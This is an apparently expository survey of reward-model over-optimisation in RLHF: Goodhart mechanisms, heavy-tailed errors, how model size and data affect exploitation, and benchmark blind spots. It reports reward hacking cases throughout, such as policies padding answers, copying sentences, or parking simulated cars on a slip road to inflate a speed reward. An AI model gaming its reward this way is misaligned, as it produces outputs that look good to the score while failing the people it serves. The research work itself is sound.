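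There is a theoretical reason for using the square root. Suppose the quality of the starting policy's answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* includes a proof that, for any positive number t, optimisation can raise average quality by at most

KL/t + tσ²/2

Setting t to √(2 KL)/σ gives the tightest limit, σ√(2 KL), or about 1.4σd. Even with a perfect reward model, the gain therefore grows at most in proportion to d. The a term in each formula has roughly this ideal form, and the b term is the amount by which the real result falls below a straight line.

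The same value of d can represent very different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. In best-of-n, the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In PPO without a penalty, it grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and some of that growth comes from changes in wording that affect neither reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a somewhat higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had found something similar with human labellers, who judged summaries from best-of-n and PPO to be about equally good at the same average proxy reward.

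*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) notes in a proof that the usual expression for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, is strictly an upper bound. If a policy nearly always writes the same answer to a prompt, choosing the best of a thousand samples hardly changes the output, so the true divergence is close to zero.

### Where the peak lies

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd. It reaches zero, and the gold reward stops rising, at

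d = a/(2b)

Putting this back into the formula gives the height of the peak:

R = (a/(2b)) × (a − a/2) = a²/(4b)

The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, twice as far out. One caption in the paper by Gao and colleagues mistakenly gives a/(2b) as the maximum score itself.

With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25, where d = 2.5 and the KL divergence is 6.25. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 6.25 gives an n of about 1,400 at the peak. The last column of the table shows the effect of halving b.

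| n | KL | d | Gold reward, b = 0.2 | Gold reward, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 | 1.46 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 | 2.50 |

The peak is quite flat. With b = 0.2, 64 samples give 92% of the maximum, and going from 1,400 samples, where the peak is, to 60,000 loses only 0.09. Halving b doubles the peak reward to 2.5, but also moves the peak to about 200 billion samples per prompt, far more than anyone would draw. At 1,400 samples, halving b raises the reward only from 1.25 to 1.87. A more robust reward model therefore helps best-of-n less in practice than the height of the peak suggests.

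Reinforcement learning can travel much further, because the developer only has to keep training. The slope of its curve is a − b − b log d, so the peak comes at

d = exp(a/b − 1), with gold reward R = b exp(a/b − 1)

If a = 1 and b = 0.5 (again invented), the peak is at d = 2.7 and the gold reward is 1.36. Halving b moves the peak to d = 20 and raises the reward to 5.0. The peak's position depends exponentially on a/b, so a modest error in estimating b produces a large error in the predicted peak. To stop training at the right moment, a developer would need very good estimates and would have to make them without a gold model.

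### Noise slows the gain

Gao and colleagues offer two main explanations for the shape of the curves. One is regressional Goodhart, in which optimisation selects for errors as well as for quality. The student with the top mark in an exam was probably a little lucky and would probably score lower in a second exam. In the same way, the answer with the highest proxy reward is probably good and probably also overrated.

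Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus an error Z, where X and Z are independent, normally distributed and average zero. Among answers with a proxy reward of s, the average gold reward is

E[X | X + Z = s] = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

This follows because the best prediction of one normal variable from another is a straight line. If the errors vary as much as the true quality does, the fraction is one half. Answers with a proxy reward of 2 then have an average gold reward of 1, and answers with a proxy reward of 6 have an average gold reward of 3. The proxy reward overstates the quality of the answers by a growing amount, from 1 to 3, but the answers still improve.

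The fraction is positive however large the errors are, so under these assumptions, raising the proxy reward can't lower the average gold reward, and noise alone can't cause the fall. Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same formula holds when the errors are small and bounded but not normally distributed. Since they observed the gold reward fall, at least one assumption must be wrong.

Selecting for a spurious feature such as length can have much the same effect as noise. The answers get longer but no more informative, so that part of the optimisation makes them neither better nor worse.

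### Leaving the familiar range can reverse it

The other explanation, extremal Goodhart, is that optimisation leads the policy to produce answers unlike those in the preference data. For those answers, the link between score and quality may weaken or reverse. Suppose answers in the data run from 50 to 200 words, and the longer ones are better. A reward model that adds one point for every 50 words would rank them correctly. But if quality starts to fall beyond 300 words, it would still score an 800-word answer 12 points above a 200-word one.

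Stiennon and colleagues found a smaller case when they tested their reward models. They added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories. Nobody on that forum is asking for advice, but posters on many other Reddit forums are, so the question often belongs in a good summary of those other posts. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the irrelevant question higher 66% of the time. A policy could exploit this by adding the question to every summary it writes.

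Gao and colleagues think this kind of failure is mainly responsible for the fall and accounts for most of the term that contains b. They reached this view largely by elimination, and did not measure how unfamiliar the answers were or test whether unfamiliarity predicted the errors. The idea fits the overlong answers they saw in other InstructGPT experiments and the overlong summaries that Stiennon and colleagues published, but the fitted curves don't establish it.

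Unfamiliar answers don't have to make the gold reward fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* presents a theoretical model in which an ideal proxy scores each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons. If the comparisons contain no information about an answer, it gets the average score, so optimisation doesn't push the policy towards it. Once the information in the data runs out, further optimisation stops helping, and the gold reward levels off instead of dropping. A real reward model extrapolates, so it may give an unfamiliar answer a very high score.

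### Errors that are larger for bad answers

The noise formula also assumes that errors are equally large for good and bad answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) drops that assumption. It studies problems whose answers are either right or wrong, and models the scores of right and wrong answers as two separate normal distributions.

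Best-of-n picks a right answer only if the best-scoring right answer beats the best-scoring wrong one. With few samples, the averages of the two distributions mostly decide the contest. With many, the spreads decide it, because the highest of a large number of draws lies far out in the tail. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls, eventually towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up at roughly

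n* = exp((μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²))

where μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation. Suppose right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.3. The reward model would rank 73% of mixed pairs correctly, which is respectable, yet n* is only about 260. If the wrong answers' standard deviation were 1.1 instead, n* would be about 5 × 10^21, and nobody would ever notice the problem. The formula is a rough guide, because it marks where the highest scores cross and not where accuracy peaks.

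There are usually many more ways to be wrong than right, so wrong answers plausibly have a wider spread of scores. Yano and colleagues report that scores from real reward models were consistent with their theory. Their result shows that normal errors can make the answers worse if they vary more for bad answers, so the earlier conclusion that noise can't do this is limited to independent normal errors.

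### When a KL penalty fails to protect quality

Developers add a KL penalty partly to keep the policy close to answers that the reward model can judge. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the proxy reward into true quality plus an error, and found that whether the penalty works depends on how common extremely large errors are.

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial losses and earthquakes are often heavy-tailed, with rare events so large that they dominate the average. Normal distributions are light-tailed, since extreme values soon become too rare to affect the average much.

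Suppose a policy behaves as before, except that it writes answers with a proxy reward above t slightly more often, raising their share to 10/t. The average proxy reward then rises by at least 10, whatever t is. The table gives the KL divergence for two invented reward distributions. Under the starting policy, the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed distribution and exp(−t) in the light-tailed one.

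| t | New share of answers above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, the policy can get the same extra reward for an ever smaller KL penalty by making its bad behaviour rarer and more extreme. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy can then reach any average reward, however high, with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. No KL coefficient prevents this. If true quality is light-tailed, so that the extreme scores come from errors, such a policy's answers are on average no better than the starting policy's. The researchers call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the theorem describes a huge apparent gain with no real improvement rather than a collapse in quality.

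With the light tail, the same extra reward always requires about 10 nats, and the penalty can work as intended. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty is weakened.

The theorem proves that a bad policy exists, but not that training would find it. In the second row of the table, the starting policy writes an answer above the threshold once in a billion attempts. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy writes, so it would have to reach such answers through a series of less extreme ones. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence.

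Best-of-n has some protection because it can make an answer at most n times as likely as before. Turning a one-in-a-billion answer into a one-in-a-hundred answer would take at least ten million samples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. That class excludes tails as heavy as the 1/t³ in the example.

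### Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, although the result for the larger model on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy writing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats, while its average reward would rise by only two or three hundredths of a point.

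These tests suggest light tails, though they covered only two reward models and the search could not be exhaustive. They measured scores rather than errors, because nobody knows the true quality of each text, but heavy-tailed errors would normally make the scores heavy-tailed too.

Under this theory, over-optimisation should not happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on quality. Policies optimised towards large errors may end up with features that people dislike, which is close to what Gao and colleagues mean by leaving the familiar range. Kwa and colleagues also say that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

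Errors that average zero at every level of quality can still be harmful if their spread depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Mediocre answers, those with quality between −1 and 1, have random errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. A mediocre answer of quality 1 needs an error of 3.5 standard deviations to reach a proxy reward of 8. An answer without error needs a true quality 8 standard deviations above average, which is vastly rarer. Nearly all the highest scores therefore belong to mediocre answers. The paper gives the limiting average quality as 0. It should be 1, the top of the mediocre range, but in both cases the answers stop improving however far the proxy reward rises.

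### The gold model is not a person

The main limit of the experiments by Gao and colleagues is that they use a reward model, the gold model, in place of people. In the riddle, the gold model scored the pothole at 0.55 and the sponge, the right answer, at 0.48. On that prompt, a move from the right answer to a worse one appears as an improvement on the gold curve.

Using a gold model in place of human judges could make over-optimisation look milder than it is. The gold model and the proxies all started from GPT-3, so they may well share faults, and exploiting a shared fault raises the gold reward too. The simulated labels were also cleaner than human ones, with no slips or disagreement to mislead the proxy. But the gold model could also make over-optimisation look worse than it is, because a heavily optimised policy writes text unlike anything the gold model was trained on. Its gold score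 is then an extrapolation, and some of the measured fall might not be a fall in quality that people would recognise.

The experiments also don't capture cases in which labellers' choices differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The people judging it approved, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have scored it highly too. Gao and colleagues also considered their policies too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warn that their formulas may not hold for systems that can.

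In the human judgements collected by Stiennon and colleagues, approval rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point, which supports the general shape of the curve. But these judgements come from one task and one reward model, so they can't confirm the formulas or the location of the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses a larger gold model, but that is still a reward model, and the paper lists a test with human preferences as future work.

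## Are small reward models more easily exploited?

With the same training data and method, a small reward model is easier to exploit than a large one. The difference grows gradually, and no experiment has found a size at which exploitation stops. The data and the starting model can matter more than size, so some reward models with 3 billion parameters make fewer mistakes than others with 8 billion. Training on few comparisons also weakens a reward model. A small policy doesn't seem to make exploitation worse, and larger policies sometimes start exploiting a score's flaws sooner.

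Researchers study this question with two kinds of experiment. In the first, they optimise a policy against the reward model's score and measure the gold reward, which tests exploitation directly. In the second, they check whether the reward model scores a prepared bad answer above a good one. A policy could exploit such an error, but this check doesn't test whether it would learn to do so in training.

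### Fewer parameters with the same data

Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the same 90,000 comparisons, then optimised the same 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each. For both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, larger proxies had a smaller b, the coefficient for how fast the gain from optimisation shrinks. b fell smoothly, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in proxy size.

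For reinforcement learning, the other coefficient, a, hardly depended on size. Small and large proxies therefore differed mainly in how soon the improvement stopped. The table uses invented values to show the effect such a trend could have. In it, a is 1 and b falls by 0.05 for each tenfold increase in size.

| Parameters in the proxy | b | KL divergence at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
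| 3 million | 0.50 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 30 million | 0.45 | 11.5 | 1.53 |
| 300 million | 0.40 | 20.1 | 1.79 |
| 3 billion | 0.35 | 41.0 | 2.24 |

In this example, a developer using the largest proxy could optimise more than five times as far, measured by KL divergence, before the answers got worse. The answers would still get worse eventually, because b never reaches zero. The real trend also doesn't extend to the smallest proxies. Gao and colleagues trained two with fewer than 3 million parameters, which did little better than chance, and left them out of the fits.

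The comparison is well controlled because only the proxy's size changed. Its main weakness is that the largest proxies are closest in size to the gold model and may share more of its faults, which could explain some of their apparent robustness.

Other controlled comparisons have found similar results. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeated the cycle of reward modelling and policy training several times. Reward models with 160 million parameters consistently led to higher gold scores than those with 70 million, especially when the researchers combined several reward models.

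In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested larger models on creative writing. Their reward models are judges that read two stories and write which is better, rather than scoring each one. They answer either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, labelled the training pairs for judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers then used each of these judges to train a 4-billion-parameter policy, and rated its stories with the gold judge.

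The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Among judges that answered immediately, the largest produced the best policy, even though this judge was more than three times the size of the policy it trained. That policy's rating peaked at 1,719, compared with 1,488 for the policy trained by a judge with 4 billion parameters. Size helped less consistently among judges that reasoned first, where the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion (1,507 against 1,451).

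### One training method, two sizes

The audit by Fein and colleagues includes two open reward models that can be compared closely on prepared answers. Both are Skywork models trained with the same pipeline, one starting from Qwen3 0.6B and the other from Qwen3 8B.

| Test | 0.6 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with a user's wrong suggestion | 43% | 24% |
| Sides with a user's correct suggestion | 84% | 96% |
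| Correlation between favoured confidence and correctness | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy lost when the correct maths solution is lengthened | 11.8 points | 13.9 points |
| Average strength of correlation with a language model's style | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The larger model followed wrong suggestions only slightly more than half as often as the smaller one. But for each reward model, the first two rows cover only the questions it could already answer, so the two models were tested on different sets of questions, and part of the gap may come from unstable scoring in the smaller model.

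Both confidence correlations are poor, though the larger model's is clearly better. The Skywork model that started from Llama 3.1, also with 8 billion parameters, reached 0.35, so changing the starting model at a fixed size made more difference than going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters within the Qwen family.

The larger model was slightly worse on the length test. Both learned from the same curated data, and a larger model can learn an overcorrection against length at least as well as a smaller one. If the fault is in the comparisons, adding parameters does nothing to correct it.

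A larger reward model can also do worse than a smaller one trained differently. AllenAI's 8-billion-parameter reward model favored wrong suggestions more often than Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter model.

### Eight reward models from different developers

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) made a wider comparison in *HARVE*, using a benchmark they built called RewardHackBench. It has 1,203 pairs of answers, 967 of which they used for testing. In each pair, one answer is sound and the other contains a deliberate flaw. About two-thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and three law students checked the results. The remaining pairs come from an existing test of general instructions.

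The flaws include invented authorities, missing steps of reasoning, agreement with the user, and polished answers to a slightly different question. In one category, "hedge stripping", the flawed version is a legal answer with its caveats removed. GRM, a reward model with 3 billion parameters, chose the sound version, which keeps the caveats, only 21% of the time.

| Reward model | Parameters | Chooses the sound answer |
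|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, from Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 67.5% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8 billion | 70.0% |
| GRM, from Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 74.2% |
| Skywork V2, from Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 82.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71.0% |
| FsfairX, from Llama 3 | 8 billion | 71.8% |
| Skywork, from Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 84.1% |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 79.9% |

The smallest model did worst, and the rank correlation between size and accuracy is about 0.6. With only eight models, that is weak evidence of a trend. The models also differ in their training data, developers and starting models, so we can't isolate the effect of size from this table. The two models with 8 billion parameters are 12 points apart, nearly as far apart as the smallest and largest models.

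The 20-billion-parameter model is ahead of the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model in six of the 13 categories, behind in five and level in two. The count against the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model is the same. The largest model's average is lower than that of either Skywork model, but these results don't support the statement by Liu, Bo and colleagues, who reported them, that it does worse than both in most categories.

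The largest model's lower average comes largely from two categories of flawed answers that address a slightly different question. In those categories, the 3-billion-parameter model was right on 79% and 86% of pairs, and the largest model on 65% and 68%. Both categories contain many pairs, so they count heavily in the average. Across the other 11 categories combined, the largest model was slightly more accurate.

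The two InternLM2 models make a fairer comparison, although their training data may differ. The larger model was more accurate in ten categories, less accurate in two and equally accurate in one. In both categories where it did worse, the flawed answers relied on fake or unsupported authority. Its accuracy in one of these was 79%, compared with 96% for the smaller model. Even where larger models do better on average, a developer can't assume that they do better against a particular flaw.

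### Fewer comparisons

Gao and colleagues trained proxies of each size on different amounts of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, every proxy did barely better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones usually improved faster. But the larger proxies needed almost as many comparisons as the smaller ones to get past that threshold, so extra parameters couldn't make up for a very small dataset. Gao and colleagues warn that this result contradicts some other findings inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to their set-up.

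They also checked whether the small datasets gave the proxies too few training steps. A reward model that gives every pair even odds has a loss of 0.693.

| Training | Loss on new pairs, averaged over proxy sizes |
|---|---|
| One pass over 2,000 comparisons | 0.686 |
| Four passes over the same 2,000 | 0.684 |
| One pass over 8,000 comparisons | 0.655 |

The last two rows involve the same number of steps. Repeating the old comparisons barely reduced the loss and didn't change the gold score, so the improvement came from the new comparisons.

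Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same loss on new pairs would be equally robust, even if one reached that loss with more parameters and the other with more data. They plotted the loss against the gold reward after best-of-1,000 and found weak support for this. If they are right, a small model and a small dataset cause much the same problem, and a developer could compensate for a small model with more data, or for a small dataset with a larger model, at least above the threshold.

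The 2,000 figure applies to general instructions labelled by a reward model. The number of comparisons a task needs depends on what people judge. Ziegler and colleagues trained policies to continue stories in a positive or a descriptive style. Labellers barely distinguished policies trained on 5,000 human choices from those trained on 20,000, preferring the 20,000-choice policy 52% of the time for one style and 53% for the other. Yet in a simulation where a sentiment classifier supplied the labels, the team needed 20,000 to 60,000 choices to nearly match the results of training on the classifier directly. Each choice picked the best of four answers, so it contained more information than a choice between two.

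The choice of answers to compare also matters. Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy to summarise Reddit posts using comparisons collected throughout training, and another using only comparisons of the starting model's summaries. Labellers preferred the first policy by 71% to 29%, and the second policy's summaries were often inaccurate. For the style tasks, the two ways of collecting data worked about equally well.

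### How much improvement a dataset can support

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* asks how far a policy can improve when its only information about quality is a set of M comparisons. Its answer is an upper limit on the average gain in gold reward:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, KL is how far the policy may move, and p is the chance that an answer in the dataset would suit a new prompt. The smaller term in the braces sets the limit. The KL term gives the σ√(2 KL) limit, which applies even when optimising against a perfect score, and the other term comes from the data.

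M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which at most 2pM suit a new prompt on average. The theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so the comparisons reveal nothing about answers outside the dataset. Choosing one of those gives average quality. The most a policy can gain is therefore the advantage of the best suitable answer in the dataset over an average one. For any positive number t, the expected advantage is at most

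log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

As with the KL limit, minimizing this over t gives the formula's data half. The 1 inside the logarithm allows the policy to give an average answer if no suitable one is better.

The limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If pM is 100, the data can support a gain of at most 3.3 standard deviations. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise the limit by 37%, to 4.5. The useful KL divergence would rise from 5.3 to 9.9 nats. For best-of-n, the number of samples worth drawing would rise from about 550 to about 54,000, roughly in proportion to the amount of data.

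The researchers also prove that a suitable dataset can come within a constant factor of the limit. They compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which reveals the complete ranking of those answers if the labels contain no mistakes.

### Testing the limit on trained reward models

In the experiments, a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. Then they tried to fit these peaks with the formula

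peak gain = a + b × f(M)

where a and b are free constants and f is one of four functions. A function that rises quickly at first and then slowly predicts that early comparisons matter most. The middle column below gives the dataset size at which each function reaches half of its total rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. R² is the share of the variation in the peaks that the curve explains, for the proxy with 0.6 billion parameters.

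| f(M) | Half the rise comes by | R² |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | about 10,000 comparisons | 0.992 |
| log M | about 13,000 | 0.990 |
| √M | about 82,000 | 0.803 |
| M | about 150,000 | 0.571 |

The theory predicts the first function. The fits clearly rule out the last two, but the first two are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. A statistical test found no difference between them for the smallest proxy, but favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies when the labels contained no noise. The result was similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a calculation that reweights sampled answers the way ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would.

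The practical conclusion that returns diminish quickly is much better established than the exact formula. The theory's explanation is also less secure than the fit. Real reward models generalize from one answer to similar ones, which the independence assumption rules out. Because a and b are free parameters, the experiment tests the shape of the curve but not the height the theory predicts.

In this design, a larger dataset also means more varied prompts and more training steps, as well as more comparisons. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, and each training step uses 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset gives one step and the largest 500. Gao and colleagues' check with repeated passes suggests that the extra steps alone don't explain the gain, but it doesn't address the variety of prompts.

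To test noisy labels, the researchers drew each label at random, using the Bradley–Terry probability for the gold model's two scores. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The peaks still rose with the amount of data, M, along a similar curve. Fitting √(log M) gave an R² of 0.951 for the smallest proxy and 0.963 for the one with 1.7 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, with an R² of 0.954.

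Changing a third of a dataset's labels by this method does less harm than it might seem, because a label is most likely to change when the two answers have nearly equal gold scores, and a wrong label then matters little. The changes are also independent, so they average out over many comparisons. When labellers all believe the same confidently stated falsehood, their errors are neither independent nor concentrated in pairs with similar scores. The test doesn't cover errors of that kind.

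### Small and large policies

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy didn't exploit a faulty reward model faster than a smaller one, even though it can write a wider range of answers. They had expected it to be faster. They optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, and got similar results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but for both policies the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was about the same.

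Gao and colleagues suggest that optimisation mostly reweights the answers a policy would already have written. If so, a larger policy has better answers to choose from, but optimisation doesn't push any harder on the score. They compared only two policy sizes, one five times the size of the other, and acknowledge that this is weak evidence for a general rule.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt got a different result in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and a video game. They wrote nine flawed reward formulas and trained policies against them, varying the policies' size by factors of 100 to 10,000. Larger policies often scored higher on the flawed formula but earned less true reward. True reward fell for five of the nine formulas, and for four of those it fell suddenly once the policy passed a certain size.

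In one traffic simulation, the policy controls some of the cars joining a motorway. The true aim is a short average journey time, but the reward is based on average speed. Small policies learned to merge with little disruption to other traffic, while large policies stopped their cars permanently on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway then never had to slow down, so the average speed rose even though the stopped cars never finished their journeys.

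More capacity didn't always hurt. In the video game, Pan and colleagues rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's score as the true reward. Larger policies flew better, survived longer and scored more points. But two other kinds of added capability, longer training and finer control, both lowered the true reward in the cases they tested, so parameter count wasn't the only cause of lower true reward.

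Several differences might explain the disagreement with Gao and colleagues. Pan and colleagues' policies learned their tasks from scratch, so finding a trick could depend on having a larger network, while a language model can already write fluent text before RLHF begins. The simulations also compared a far wider range of sizes. Their rewards were formulas with a specific flaw, whereas a learned reward model's errors may be scattered over many kinds of answer.

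More recent experiments with language models fall between the two results. Raychev and colleagues used the same method to train policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters against a fixed 4-billion-parameter judge. When the judge answered immediately, larger policies wrote better stories according to the gold judge, and the largest policy was still near its best after 450 of about 460 steps.

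When the judge reasoned first, the largest policy reached the highest peak but also declined soonest. It peaked at around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, and the two smallest near the end of training. The larger policies may have found the judge's weaknesses earlier, or they may simply have changed more with each training step. Each result also comes from a single run. The same four sizes gave different patterns with the two judges, so the effect of policy size depends on the judge.

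The gold ratings could have missed some exploitation at any model size. The gold judge compares stories two at a time, so it can't detect when a policy starts to write the same opening for every prompt. In the run where both the policy and the immediate judge had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the policy's best point began with the same line.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested larger policies, of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini rewarded their medical answers by checking them against a list of criteria. During training, it began to credit answers with criteria it hadn't credited before, and a panel of reference judges rejected some of these new credits. The panel gave the larger policies higher rewards overall, but the share of new credits it rejected grew at a comparable rate for all three. The judge used a checklist rather than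 learned scores, but the result counts against the idea that only small policies exploit a weak judge.

### When the reward model and policy shrink together

Some often-cited results come from experiments in which the reward model and the policy are the same size. Ziegler and colleagues started both from a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. Their summarisation policies became what they call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and mainly learned to skip irrelevant introductions. Labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people.

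The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. Some labellers apparently also checked whether a sentence appeared in the source to test its accuracy quickly. The researchers agreed with the labellers on the best of four Reddit summaries only 46% of the time. They agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. A larger reward model would have predicted the same labellers' choices at least as well, so it would probably have rewarded copying too. Nothing suggests that the system's small size caused the failure.

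Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, compared several sizes. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two variants. These methods need no separate reward model, because the policy's own probabilities imply a score:

implied score = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the same Reddit summaries, using the same methods and the same seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point, performed worst and showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. The largest was less prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none with one of the methods.

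Rafailov and colleagues measured the role of length by fitting a straight line that predicts the logarithm in the formula from each answer's length. Length explained much more of the variation in the smallest model than in the two larger ones. It also explained more when a strong penalty kept a model of any size close to its starting point. The researchers propose that a model with little capacity, or little room to change, relies on simple features such as length because it can't learn subtler ones.

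That explanation fits what happens when a separate reward model can't detect quality and uses length instead. The experiment holds the data and training methods fixed, so size probably did cause the difference. But in DPO the same parameters produce both the answers and the implied score, so the smallest model may have done badly because it was bad at scoring answers, bad at writing them, or both.

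## Do benchmark scores reveal a fragile reward model?

A reward-model benchmark tests how well a reward model ranks answers chosen in advance, but optimisation depends on which answers score highest among all those a policy can write. Developers still rely on benchmarks because the direct test, training a policy against every candidate reward model and having people judge the results, is slow and expensive.

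### What a benchmark counts

*RewardBench* (2024) is a collection of prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher, no matter by how much. Random guessing gets 50%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. Most prompts come with one correct answer and three wrong ones. The reward model has to score the correct answer above all three, so guessing gets 25%. Some wrong answers contain subtle factual errors that a language model was asked to make. Others break an instruction that a program can check, such as "Answer without the letter u".

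Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The top model, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, scored 84.1% overall. It scored 98.4% at spotting answers that miss the point of the question, but only 66.3% on precise instructions. The precise-instructions category has just 160 prompts, so that score has a standard error of nearly four points from sampling alone.

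In one category, the size of the gaps between scores also counts. The prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a reward model should score all of them above any wrong one. It earns further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

### Two reward models with the same accuracy

Suppose half the answers a policy writes are good. Reward model A scores good answers 1 and bad answers 0, except that one bad answer in twenty contains an odd phrase that makes the model score it 10. Reward model B also scores good answers 1 and bad answers 0, except that it scores one good answer in twenty −1. If a benchmark pairs good answers with bad ones at random, both models rank 95% of the pairs correctly. The table shows how often best-of-n selects a good answer with each model.

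| n | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 85% | 92% |
| 16 | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 64 | 20% | over 99.9% |
| 256 | 0.2% | over 99.9% |

The bad answers that A overrates make up 2.5% of what the policy writes. With 64 samples, there is an 80% chance that at least one of them appears, and A then always picks a bad answer. The user would do better choosing an answer at random. B's mistakes only make it overlook some good answers, and a large sample contains plenty of others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) similarly criticises accuracy for treating every disagreement with the true reward as harmful, although different errors affect a policy's training in different ways.

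A benchmark with three wrong answers per prompt would partly separate the two models, with A scoring 86% and B 95%, but only because the odd phrase is common. If the phrase occurred in one bad answer out of 10,000, a benchmark with 5,000 bad answers would have a 61% chance of containing no example of it, and A would then get a perfect score. Reinforcement learning could still make the phrase common once the policy had produced it by chance.

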